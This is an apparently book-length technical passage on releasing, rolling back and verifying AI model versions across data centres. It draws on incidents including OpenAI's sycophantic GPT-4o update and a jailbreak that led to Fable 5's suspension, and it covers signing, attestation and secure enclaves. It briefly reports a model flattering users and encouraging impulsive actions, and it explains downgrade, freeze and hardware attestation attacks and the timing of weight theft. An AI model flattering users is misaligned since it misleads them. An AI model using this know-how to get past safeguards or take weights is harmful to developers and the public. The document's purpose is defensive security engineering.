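In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) as soon as it confirms their severity. It also promises to set up a team that monitors reports around the clock. The promise includes no deadline for getting the fix to every copy of the model.

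### Mismatched parts and moving conversations

Midway through a release, new weights can end up running with an old classifier or system prompt. As in the earlier example of two teams, this can leave a service without protection. In practice, it may cause a small drop in quality that takes days to trace.

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in its programming tool, Claude Code. Because the new model tended to write at length, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. The line also applied to two older models. Weeks of internal tests had found no problem, but a broader test later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company now tests every change to that prompt on each model separately and applies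 model-specific changes only to the intended model.

A site needs a separate rule for conversations that are under way during a switch. The KV cache holds intermediate results computed with version 7's weights, so version 8 has to process the whole conversation again before its first reply. If the site moves every conversation at once, this extra work arrives in a burst. Letting each conversation finish on the version that started it avoids the burst but may keep version 7 running for days.

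When an update is a safety fix, conversations in progress shouldn't finish on the old version, because someone partway through getting dangerous help could continue. Moving them to the new version doesn't fully solve the problem, because version 8 will have version 7's earlier answers in its context, and these may make it more likely to continue helping. The developer should test the fix on conversations that already contain harmful answers, and end any live conversations that the classifier flags.

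Tests that use only fresh conversations miss faults that appear only in resumed ones. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning at every later turn as well, so the model kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

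### Releasing the parts as one numbered set

The remedy for mismatches is to give each tested combination a number of its own. Call it a *bundle*:

| Bundle | Weights | Classifier | System prompt | Serving software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 40 |
| 31 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 41 |
| 32 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 41 |

The version record names a bundle, and the gateway attaches the bundle number to each request. A machine that doesn't run that bundle refuses the request, so weights 8 never run with classifier 5. During a staged release, the gateway needs both the old and new classifiers and prompts, but these are small enough to keep side by side. If the sites use several types of chip, the bundle has to list the serving software for each type. It should also name any other model that takes over blocked requests.

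Bundles make going back simple, but going back can undo too much. Suppose bundle 31 contains a good safety fix and a bad prompt. Going back to bundle 30 would remove both. Engineers could instead make a bundle 32 that restores the old prompt and keeps the fix, but they would have to test it first because nobody has run weights 8 with prompt 11. A developer can save time in an emergency by testing the combinations it is most likely to need before the release.

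### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

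The stages before launch hadn't stopped the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users in a small trial liked the new version, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response. A longer trial might not have helped, since the ratings OpenAI was watching favoured the sycophantic behaviour. OpenAI suspects the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, which is a reason to test changes together as well as separately.

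OpenAI made the quick change to the prompt before the slower change of weights, which is the right order for an urgent fix. But going back took about 24 hours, roughly as long as the original release. OpenAI says it took that long to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. If traffic moved back evenly over that day, the withdrawn version still gave half of the day's answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the product had 500 million weekly users. Neither account mentions sites or regions, so outsiders can't tell whether some places waited the full 24 hours or whether the prompt change reached every copy on Sunday night.

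### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults caused Claude to give some users worse answers, although the weights were correct. Anthropic ran the model on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives unusually detailed timings.

From 5 August, the routing system sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. This initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August greatly increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one request go to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to return to the same server, and some users got poor answers repeatedly.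 A developer who keeps conversations on one version during a canary takes the same risk, because the same few people are repeatedly exposed to any fault in the new version.

Anthropic released the routing fix on 4 September. It reached Anthropic's own platform and Google Cloud by 16 September and Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, by 18 September, two weeks after the release. The report doesn't explain the delay or give how many sites still lacked the fix on any given day. The fault was much rarer on the two clouds, which may have made the work there less urgent.

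The other two faults affected only Anthropic's own platform. A wrong setting on the TPU servers, introduced on 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers until Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. At about the same time, new code for choosing words removed a workaround that had been hiding a fault in the TPU compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. Anthropic went back to the old code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after users' reports suggested it had the same problem. It later did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

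Anthropic had used canary groups throughout. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Comparing version numbers across the sites would not have revealed them either, since every copy had the right weights. Operators therefore have to make sure an update reaches every combination of weights, software and chip, and test the answers each one gives. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

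### Suspending and restoring Claude Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government cited national security and ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5 for everyone.

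Other companies had to carry out the suspension too. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves a notice, timed about four hours after the order, in which AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions. Notion, whose software uses Claude, disabled Fable 5 separately and moved the agents that relied on it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) lists that step at 3:04 a.m. on 13 June, without a time zone. These are the times of announcements, and no public account gives the time when the last copy stopped responding.

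Blocking access is much faster than replacing weights because gateways can refuse requests while the model stays loaded. Anthropic and AWS don't mention whether any site unloaded or deleted its copy, so a thief may have had as many places to steal Fable 5 from during the suspension as before it.

The government was concerned about a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) describes the returning model as the same one with only the classifiers changed, so Anthropic in effect released a new bundle with the old weights.

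This order of events resembles read-one-write-all. With every route closed, the developer could install the classifier everywhere before reopening any of them, so no user would be served the old combination. The model was unavailable for 19 days, which few developers would accept for an ordinary fix.

Access returned in stages after the government lifted its order on 30 June. Anthropic reopened its own platforms the next day, with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft to follow as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports a test on the afternoon of 1 July, Japanese time. Requests through AWS's US route succeeded, three attempts at global routing from Northern Virginia failed, and another AWS interface didn't recognise the model in any of five regions. These results show that access differed by route that day, but they don't prove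 that any region lacked the weights, since one error from Tokyo concerned data-retention settings. In its account, Anthropic doesn't explain how it checked that the new classifier was in place on each route before opening it.

### How long to keep an old version

The developer can go back to version 7 only if it keeps a copy. But version 7 lacks the safety fix, and someone could steal the copy, an operator could load it by mistake, or an attacker inside a site could load it on purpose.

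Keeping the old version often adds little to the loss from theft. Storing version 7 next to version 8 doesn't make a break-in more likely, and a thief who has version 8 can train its new refusals away. The old version is worth more to a thief if the developer removed dangerous knowledge from version 8 instead of teaching it to refuse. A separate archive adds another place to break into. In the example, the theft formula would then give a yearly risk of 6.8% instead of 5.9%, unless the archive holds only encrypted files and the key is elsewhere.

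Loading an old version by mistake may be the more likely problem. According to AWS's account of its October 2025 outage, quoted in Willison (2025), one process had just applied a new plan for network addresses when a delayed process overwrote it with a much older one. A clean-up program then deleted the older plan as out of date, although it was now in use, and every address disappeared. A model developer could lose a version in the same way. To prevent this, each order to load a version should include the version record's counter, so that a site can reject any order with a lower count than the last one it followed. The clean-up program should check the record just before it deletes anything, and the machines involved should confirm that they aren't using the files.

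The incidents give some idea of how long a developer needs a way back:

| Fault | Introduced | Developer began going back | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Stray characters on TPUs | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault, Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9–10 |
| Compiler fault, Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September | 17–18 |

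Only the GPT-4o case involved older weights, and four cases are too few to be conclusive. But a developer who deleted the old version after a day would have had nothing to return to in any of them. Keeping it for thirty days would have been enough in all four cases. With monthly releases, that means storing one old version at a time.

The old version doesn't have to be equally easy to load for all of that time:

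| Where the old version is | Who can load it | Time to go back | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| In accelerator memory | The site | Seconds | First day after the switch |
| On each site's disk, encrypted | The site, once the developer sends the key | About 2.5 hours in batches | First 30 days |
| In the master store, encrypted with a divided key | Any three of five key-holders | Three hours or more | Research or legal duties |
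| Nowhere, or only as files whose key is gone | Nobody | Never | After that |

Each version needs its own encryption key. The developer can then destroy every copy of version 7's key to make all of that version's encrypted files useless, including any on forgotten disks. This does not affect a copy that is still loaded in memory or one that a thief has already decrypted.

If version 7 has a dangerous flaw, keeping the option to return to it is hard to justify, even briefly. The developer can instead bundle the old weights with a classifier strict enough to cover the flaw, much as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5. If no classifier is good enough, the developer should use a less capable model as the fallback and remove version 7's key from the sites as soon as version 8 is stable.

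Promises to customers can make it harder to replace a flawed version. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 9 June 2027 as the earliest date the model may be retired from the platform. Anthropic could change the classifier without affecting that date, but if it replaced the weights to fix a flaw, it would be unclear whether customers were still getting the model they had been promised. A developer who wants to be free to destroy a flawed version should promise to keep a named model available, not a particular set of weights. Customers who have tested their software against one exact version will probably object.

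## Proving which version each copy runs

A developer can update or retire only the copies it knows about. If an engineer made a spare copy of version 7 and forgot about it, no release will update it, and destroying version 7's key won't retire it if its files are unencrypted. The developer therefore needs a register of copies and a way to check each entry.

### A register of copies

For each copy, the register should record its place, its version, the key that decrypts it, the person or team responsible, and the date of the last check. In the five-site example, part of the register might look like this on 20 June, two days after the release of version 8:

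| Place | Version | Key | Owner | Last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master store, disk | 7 and 8 | One for each version | Release team | 20 June |
| Site 1, disk | 8 | Site 1's key for version 8 | Site 1 operations | 20 June |
| Site 1, accelerator memory | 8 | None, already decrypted | Site 1 operations | 20 June |
| Site 5, disk | 7 | Site 5's key for version 7 | Site 5 operations | 17 June |
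| Conversion server | 7 | None, never encrypted | An engineer who left in May | Never |

Site 5's entry dates from before the release, so the site may have missed version 8 or may have updated since the last check.

A typical forgotten copy sits on the conversion server, where an engineer who converts the weights for another type of chip may leave the original, unencrypted files behind. Other copies remain in automatic backups, with evaluation teams and on failed disks awaiting repair. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on protecting models while they run, recommends destroying the unencrypted files as soon as the encrypted ones are ready, because unencrypted files are easier to steal.

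Other records can reveal copies missing from the register. Nobody can use an encrypted copy without requesting its key, so a request from an unlisted machine points to an unlisted copy. Unencrypted copies need no key, but they are hard to hide from a scan for very large files, and network logs should show a terabyte transfer.

### What European rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a duty to keep such a register. Independent experts wrote the code to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the register duty.

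Signatories agree to keep a secure internal register of every device and location where they store the weights. This duty appears to cover closed models that the public can use only through a website. Although its heading refers to "unreleased" parameters, signatories must protect a model until they offer its weights for download or securely delete them.

The code does not require the register to list each copy's version, key, owner or last check. A separate report to the EU's AI Office must describe the versions on the market, but does not have to include where each one runs. A developer could meet both requirements without either document showing that site 5 still has version 7.

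The code also lets a developer replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. It exempts a model from the security duties if the model is less capable than one anyone can download.

Another form under the code, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, calls for evidence of a model's authenticity where available. The suggested evidence is a hash for a model that the developer distributes as files and a web address for one that it offers as a service. Unlike a hash, which identifies one exact set of weights, a web address can stay the same when the weights behind it change.

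Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model already in use. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as the most extreme measures available. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says enforcement begins on 2 August 2026.

The Act defines recall for AI *systems*, which are products built on models, not for models themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, recall means any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. If the same meaning applies to models, a developer could probably comply by blocking requests at the gateway, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, without deleting any weights. To disable copies in customers' own buildings, the developer would need the register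 to find them.

The UK has a similar code on AI security. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), both developers and the organisations that operate AI systems are expected to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including the connections between them.

### Reports, hashes and signatures

A developer can check an entry in the register in several ways. The table lists them from weakest to strongest:

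| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own report | The version number in the site's settings | Whether the settings match the weights in use |
| Hash | The stored files match a published list | Who published the list, and which weights are in memory |
| Signature | The developer published the list | Whether the version is still current, and which weights are in memory |
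| Hardware attestation | Approved software started on genuine hardware | Which weights it loaded, unless the design covers that too, and physical attacks |

Having each machine report its version number takes almost no resources and catches most accidental errors, such as a download that failed overnight. But a machine can report version 8 from its settings while version 7 is still in memory, and an intruder who controls the site can make its machines report any number.

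A *hash function* such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, the fingerprint mentioned earlier. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A large model consists of many files, so the developer lists each file's hash in a *manifest*. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a standards group that works on the origins of digital content, suggests a top-level manifest for the whole model.

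A dishonest site could save the right hashes and repeat them after changing its files. To prevent this, the developer can send a random number and ask the site to hash it together with its files, so the site can't prepare the answer in advance.

To save time, the developer can check only a few blocks of the files. Suppose a 1 TB copy consists of a million blocks of 1 MB. If 5% of the weights changed between versions 7 and 8, and the changes are scattered, each block contains about 50,000 changed weights, so checking one block is enough to tell the versions apart. Tampering is harder to find. If an attacker changes a single block, a check of 300 random blocks has only a 0.03% chance of including it.

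Hashes help only if the site has a genuine manifest to compare them with. An attacker who controls the download server could replace the weights and the manifest together. To prevent this, the developer signs the manifest with a private key, and each site checks the signature with a public key it received in advance. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a foundation for checking a model's origin and integrity. A signature can't reveal tampering that happened before signing, and anyone who steals the private key can sign altered weights.

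### Why a valid signature does not stop a downgrade attack

Suppose version 7 has a dangerous flaw that version 8 fixes. An attacker inside site 3 deletes version 8 and restores version 7's files. The site loads the flawed model because every hash matches version 7's manifest, and the manifest's signature is genuine, since the developer did publish version 7.

The version record's counter prevents this if each signed manifest includes it. If version 7's manifest has counter 41 and version 8's has 42, a site that has accepted 42 refuses anything lower. The developer can still order a rollback by signing a new manifest with counter 43 that names version 7's files.

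The site has to protect the stored number, because an attacker who can replace a terabyte of weights can probably edit a small file. Many servers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that can hold a counter that only goes up. A newly built site has no stored number, so it should get the minimum from the version record before loading anything.

### Attacks that withhold an update

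The counter doesn't help a site that never receives the manifest for version 8. An attacker on the connection to site 3 can block that manifest and let other traffic through. The site still has a valid signature and the highest counter it has received, so nothing appears wrong. Security engineers call this a *freeze attack*.

Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) showed in *A Look in the Mirror* how easily someone could become able to supply Linux users with outdated software. They rented a server under an invented name, and five Linux distributions accepted it as an official mirror, a server that passes their software on to users. A mirror can't forge the distribution's signature, but it can keep offering old software with known flaws.

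The signed statement that tells a site which version is current should have an expiry date. If the site needs a new statement every day, an attacker who blocks all updates can go unnoticed for at most a day. But signing a statement every day requires a key on a networked machine, where thieves can reach it more easily, so new weights should be approved with a separate key that stays offline.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for distributing software updates, solves this by using different keys for different jobs:

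| Role | What its key signs | Example schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | Every day |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current manifests | At each release |
| Targets | The manifest, with the hashes of the files | At each release |
| Root | The list of keys for all the roles | Once a year |

A site first fetches the timestamp and checks its signature, version number and expiry date. It then fetches the snapshot that the timestamp names, the manifest that the snapshot names, and finally the weights. If someone has replaced any of these with an older version, the version numbers or hashes won't match. The snapshot also prevents an attacker from combining new weights with an old classifier, if the developer lists both in it.

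A thief who steals only the timestamp key can keep signing fresh timestamps for an old snapshot. That would hide version 8 from a site that hasn't received it, but wouldn't make any site accept altered weights. A thief with more of the keys could sign a snapshot numbered one million, which would make sites reject the developer's real releases as too old. To recover, the developer uses the root keys to replace the stolen ones, and the sites then discard the inflated number.

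TUF controls which updates a computer accepts, but doesn't make the computer stop running software it already has. The developer has to add a rule for that, most simply by refusing to renew the site's lease. TUF's expiry dates, like leases, depend on the site's clock. An attacker who sets the clock back a week can make an expired timestamp valid again, so the site should compare its clock with several outside sources.

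### Releasing the key only to approved software

The checks so far cover stored files. To control what reaches accelerator memory, the developer can use confidential computing and give the key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. The software runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read.

The process that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe has four main steps:

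1. The site copies the encrypted weights into the protected environment, where a small program called the loader is running.
2. The hardware signs a statement of which software has started, together with a one-time public key from the loader. This signed statement is the *attestation*.
3. A key service checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it. Only that loader can read the key, which it uses to decrypt the weights.

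The statement in step 2 comes from measurements taken while the machine starts. The TPM hashes each piece of software and combines the result with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

Changing any piece, or the order in which the pieces start, changes the final value. A malicious program that starts late can't remove its own measurement or those of earlier programs.

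Attestation of the loader doesn't reveal which weights it loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loader that works with many models and rarely needs changing, so its measurements would be the same for version 7 and version 8. If each version has its own key, the service's log shows which version each machine could decrypt. Alternatively, the loader can hash the weights as it reads them and include the hash in another signed statement.

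Separate keys also stop an attacker from mixing versions. AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one operation, so a 1 TB model must be encrypted in at least 15 pieces. If both versions used the same key, an attacker could swap in a piece from version 7, and the loader might accept it unless it also checked the piece against the manifest. Separate keys prevent this because the old piece won't decrypt with the new version's key.

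Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that keeps most of the serving software outside the protected environment, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. The loader runs only programs signed by a build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. The company might later require a safety classifier's signature before the model can run, which would stop anyone who controls the outer software from bypassing the classifier.

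Anthropic called the work early research when it published the design in June 2025. Not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, so the company still relied on its computing providers for the physical security of the data centres and for the hypervisor, the software that separates customers' virtual machines.

NVIDIA has a reference architecture for running closed models on sites the customer controls, including its own data centre. The weights arrive encrypted, and the key service checks the hardware, the guest system, the rules it runs under and the state of the GPU before releasing the key. The customer can then run the model but can't read its weights, and the developer can't see the customer's prompts. This would reduce the risk of weights being stolen from customers' buildings, although the customer still has physical access to the machines.

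### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own service, which may already support attestation. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without attestation.

The developer can instead run the service on its own machines, which removes that danger. It then has to secure the connection to each site and write the code that checks attestations, which is easy to get wrong.

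The third choice is to run the service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's two highest security levels in effect require this. This is hard to build, partly because some protected environments have nowhere to store a key permanently. It also brings back the problem of replication, because if each of the five sites has its own key service, a developer that wants to retire version 7 has to update all five, including any that are out of contact.

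Wherever the service is, its list of approved software has to stay current. Suppose loader 3 has a flaw that loader 4 fixes, but the service still approves both. An attacker can start loader 3 on genuine hardware, obtain the key with a valid attestation, and then use the flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". It is a downgrade attack on the loader instead of the model, and the developer can prevent it by removing loader 3 from the list.

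### Retiring a version by refusing its key

Once all the stored copies depend on the key service, the developer can retire version 7 by refusing to release its key. Like destroying the key, this stops anyone from loading the encrypted copies but doesn't affect a copy already decrypted in memory.

The loader must keep the key only in protected memory, because a key saved to disk would let the site load version 7 again. Thieves may also keep encrypted weights in the hope of getting the key later, so the developer should eventually destroy the key instead of just refusing requests for it.

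Copies of version 7 already in memory can keep running long after the developer refuses the key. If each copy restarts at random, once every 30 days on average, about 79 of a site's 100 copies will still be running version 7 a week later. The developer therefore needs leases to stop the running copies, as well as key control to prevent anyone from loading the version again.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This gives intruders fewer chances to request a key. But after a power cut, someone has to connect the service before the site can reload the model.

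### Physical attacks on the hardware

Attestation can be trusted only if the hardware's signing key stays secret. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access could extract such keys from current server processors. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic.

The attack works because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so repeated values produce repeated patterns. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys from protected environments made by Intel and AMD. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine appear protected. The researchers also used the attack to undermine NVIDIA's attestation for GPUs. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections.

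If the key service accepts any genuine machine of the right type, the attacker can buy a similar server, extract its key at home, and use a forged attestation to request the key to the weights, all without entering a data centre. The service can prevent this by accepting only machines in the register. The attacker then has to reach one of those machines, which is probably easiest in a customer's building or at a repair company.

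The EU code asks signatories to use confidential computing "as appropriate" and separately to restrict who can enter their data centres. After *TEE.fail*, those entry restrictions look at least as important as the attestation they protect.

### Comparing answers from outside

A customer or regulator usually can't inspect a site's disks or receive its attestations, but can send it prompts. Identical copies can answer the same prompt differently, so a statistical test compares many answers.

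Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from the service under test and from a reference copy of the model. They measured how similar the answers within each set were, and compared that with the similarity between the two sets. If *k* is the similarity of two answers, *x* and *x′* come from the service, and *y* and *y′* from the reference, the difference is

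average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the measured difference between them is close to zero. The similarity measure compared two texts position by position. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much.

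The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across changes such as compression to fewer bits, watermarking and fine-tuning, with an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A different number format or a fault in the serving software can also change the answers, so this doesn't prove that those services used the wrong weights.

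*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensitive test for services that return the probability the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. Each query generates only one such word or fragment, and the test compares the average probabilities. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A safety fine-tune may take hundreds of steps, so the test should easily distinguish version 8 from version 7. Many developers of closed models don't share these probabilities with customers, but they can still run the test themselves.

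A stale copy is easier to detect when each site is tested separately. If the gateway spreads requests evenly over all five sites and only one is stale, four-fifths of the answers come from version 8. Any difference in the average shrinks to a fifth, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many requests.

The threshold for an alarm also has to be strict. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 91 false alarms a year if the developer ran it daily at five sites. At a rate of 0.1%, it would raise about two.

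If the developer knows which prompts trigger version 7's flaw, it can test each site with those instead. Suppose version 7 gives a harmful answer to such a prompt half the time and version 8 almost never does. The chance that a site still running version 7 refuses ten times in a row is about 0.1%. However, a classifier might block the prompts before they reach the model, so the test has to bypass it.

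A dishonest operator could recognise test prompts and send only those to version 8. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and varying their prompts. The statistical tests are harder to recognise because they work with everyday questions like any other customer's.

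## Updating sites that are closed to the network

A developer can check which version an ordinary site runs and send it a new one within the hour. The best-protected sites take much longer to update, because the barriers that keep people from stealing the weights also slow the developer.

### Weight enclaves and the cap on outgoing data

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe sites meant to withstand SL5 attackers, the most capable states working on a top priority. They belong to a task force that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, wants US AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. The standard, a preliminary draft (version 0.1) published in March, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

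Under the draft, every system that needs direct access to the weights, whether for training, fine-tuning or answering prompts, runs inside a *weight enclave*, an isolated part of a single facility. The enclaves belong to a larger network that has no outside connections and nothing the public can reach. The main intended user is a company whose models do much of its AI research, so the design could suit a model that the developer uses only internally, but it doesn't suit the five public sites in the example.

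A developer can have enclaves at several facilities but can't connect them directly by network. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how fast data can leave. The cap should make theft impractically slow even if thieves get past every other defence and nobody notices. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media, such as disk drives.

The draft leaves the size of the cap open, because it depends on the model and the expected attackers. Suppose that it is 1 megabit a second, and that data can come in at 10 gigabits a second:

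| What has to move | Size | Time to leave | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1,000 GB | 93 days | 13 minutes |
| Delta, 30% of weights changed | 425 GB | 39 days | 6 minutes |
| Delta, 5% of weights changed | 100 GB | 9.3 days | 80 seconds |
| Delta, at Fireworks' ratio | 20 GB | 1.9 days | 16 seconds |
| Small adapter | 9 GB | 20 hours | 7 seconds |

A thief would need 93 days to get the full model out, but the developer would need nearly two days to send even a small delta to one other enclave. Sending it separately to four enclaves would take more than a week.

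Stealing the model may also take less than 93 days. A thief who first compresses it to four bits per parameter halves the time to 46 days, though the copy would probably lose some quality. If thieves control all five enclaves in a group, they can take a different fifth of the model from each and finish in less than 19 days. To keep the time at 93 days, the developer would have to cut each enclave's cap to a fifth of its current level. Extra enclaves would then add no capacity for sending out answers.

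That capacity is already small. At 2,000 bytes an answer, a 1-megabit link carries about 62 answers a second, but each site in the example has to send 200. Thiergart and colleagues state that the method assumes a model much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. They suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out, combining results, or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

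### Why a site that only receives is easier to update

The draft caps only outgoing data, so an enclave can receive a terabyte quickly if the sender is fast enough. But the developer has to fine-tune version 8 inside an enclave, and the result can leave only as fast as that enclave's cap allows. A receiving enclave with a 10-gigabit link would still get the files at 1 megabit a second.

A developer could avoid this by keeping the master store outside the enclaves, behind a fast outgoing link. Every enclave could then fetch version 8 in 13 minutes, but thieves would target the master store instead. The arrangement makes sense only if the store holds encrypted files and the keys are kept elsewhere. Even then, the files have to leave the training enclave first.

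The draft lets systems that don't need the weights, including lower-risk models, run outside the enclave. A separate classifier and the software that adds the system prompt could both run there, so engineers could update these safeguards without a delivery to the enclave. But neither would restrain an intruder who reached the model from inside the enclave.

Incoming data is also a risk, because an attacker who can't extract the weights may try to send in something harmful. Under the draft, all data from outside the organisation waits in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening. People review what the screening flags, though the developer may choose to check only a sample. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that today's screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

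The rules for software are stricter. Only approved code may run in an enclave, and engineers have to write, test and sign it outside. The accelerators check signatures even on the small programs that carry out each mathematical operation. If version 8 needs new serving software, the weights can't be used until that software has gone through the whole process. The signature rules cover only code and firmware, so the developer would have to add the signed manifest and counter that protect the weights against a downgrade attack.

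### Sending drives by courier

For most updates, sending a drive by courier is faster than using the capped link. If a courier takes a day, the link is faster only for files under about 11 GB. A full copy fits on one drive and, at 500 MB a second, takes about half an hour to write and another half hour to read. Four couriers can travel at once, so four remote enclaves could have version 8 a day or so after it is ready.

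Each drive holds another copy of the weights. Sending twelve releases a year to four enclaves takes 48 deliveries, and the developer has to register, track and wipe every drive. An encrypted drive can be left out of the theft formula unless the courier also carries the key.

Staffing may be harder to arrange than transport. The draft calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations, and for operations on weights, at least one must come from the most thoroughly vetted group. Two authorised people must also be present in the protected area. To accept an urgent fix at any hour, a site has to fill two posts around the clock, which takes at least ten people. Five such sites need at least 50, more than the "low tens" of people some of RAND's experts would allow to access the weights.

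### Whether a long-distance link can be safe enough

The draft does allow encrypted links between facilities in the wider network. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic. The second device also makes the link less reliable. If each device is up 99% of the time and blocks all traffic when it fails, adding the second doubles the link's downtime to about a week a year. Spare pairs would reduce the downtime, and sites that renew short leases over such a link would need them, but the draft lists how to arrange them as an open question.

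Traffic from an enclave also needs physical protection outside the secured area, even if it is encrypted. The draft specifies hardened conduits and alarms, which engineers can build between neighbouring buildings but hardly between continents.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open the larger question of whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against such attackers, even with several encryption devices in series. If not, large transfers will have to stay on physical media, and training one model across distant sites may become impractical. They mention daily deliveries of training updates as a speculative workaround. A developer who releases a version once a month has a much easier problem, because a day's delay is only about a thirtieth of the time between releases.

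### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a narrower kind of closed site, which runs finished models but doesn't train them. The design strictly separates parts of the system and uses *data diodes*, devices that let data through in only one direction. It keeps features to a minimum and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components.

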